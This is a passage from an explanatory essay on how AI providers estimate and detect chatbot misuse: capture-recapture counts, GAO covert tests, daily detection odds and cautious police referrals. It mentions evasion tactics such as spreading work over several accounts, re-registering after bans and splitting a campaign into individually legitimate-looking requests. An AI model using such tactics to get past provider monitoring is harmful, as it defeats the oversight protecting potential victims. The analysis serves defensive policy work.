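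A provider could roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Suppose an automated system finds 60 bad accounts, outside tips lead to 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The automated system found half of the accounts identified through tips, so it may have found about half of all bad accounts. That would make the total about 120. The two methods together found 80, so they would have missed about 40.

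This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two lists are independent. A careful criminal probably avoids both kinds of detection, so the true number would be higher than 120. Even so, readers would learn more from a low estimate of the missing cases than from another selection of detected cases.

Better evidence about violent groups will have to come partly from outside the companies. In March 2026, August Pfluger, a Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, asked the GAO to assess how malicious groups use generative AI and AI agents. In his letter, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026), he warned that the challenges of countering these threats "are not well understood". The GAO's covert tests don't provide this evidence because they measure what someone could obtain from a chatbot, not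 how many people are trying.

### What a provider can still do after a filter fails

In the GAO's tests, one company suspended the covert account only after testing had ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and the GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. By then, a real attacker could already have copied the plan.

Monitoring is more useful against projects that take a long time. If a provider has an independent chance q of detecting a user on any given day, the chance that a project lasting d days finishes undetected is:

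(1 − q)ᵈ

If a provider has a 5% chance of detecting misuse each day, someone who needs one day has a 95% chance of finishing undetected, while someone who needs 60 days has less than a 5% chance. Real detection doesn't work this evenly, but the difference helps explain why threat reports contain so many long operations and why the same monitoring would do little against a plan that takes an afternoon. Filters that only slow people down are also useful, because each extra day gives the provider another chance to notice.

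Attackers can weaken this protection by spreading their work over several accounts or opening a new one after a ban. Detection still slows them down, and a provider that has identified one operation can look for others that behave similarly. Anthropic says that in every case it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies. The espionage campaign shows why detection matters, because its work was split into requests that looked legitimate individually.

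Providers can also use logs to change how a chatbot treats later requests, as OpenAI does when it gives stricter answers after warning signs in recent chats. A question about weapons is more likely to be dangerous if the user has been writing about hurting a colleague, so the provider can refuse more of that user's questions without affecting everyone else.

#### When to call the police

Reporting a user to the police can help when the user already has the information. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. The company also didn't break the number down, so readers can't tell how many referrals concerned an imminent attack.

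Mistakenly referring a user to the police is much worse than mistakenly refusing a request. If software alone decided whom to refer, most of its flags would be wrong, as with other rare harms, because few users are planning violence. Some of those flagged would be novelists or people describing violent thoughts because they want help. People may stop asking for help if they expect a visit from the police.

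A provider therefore needs people to review the flags before it refers anyone, and it needs a high threshold for referral. With that caution, it will sometimes miss a real attacker or act too late. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. The most useful addition would be the number of referrals that police investigated and found justified, because the total number of referrals can rise either when the company catches more attackers or when it reports more innocent people.
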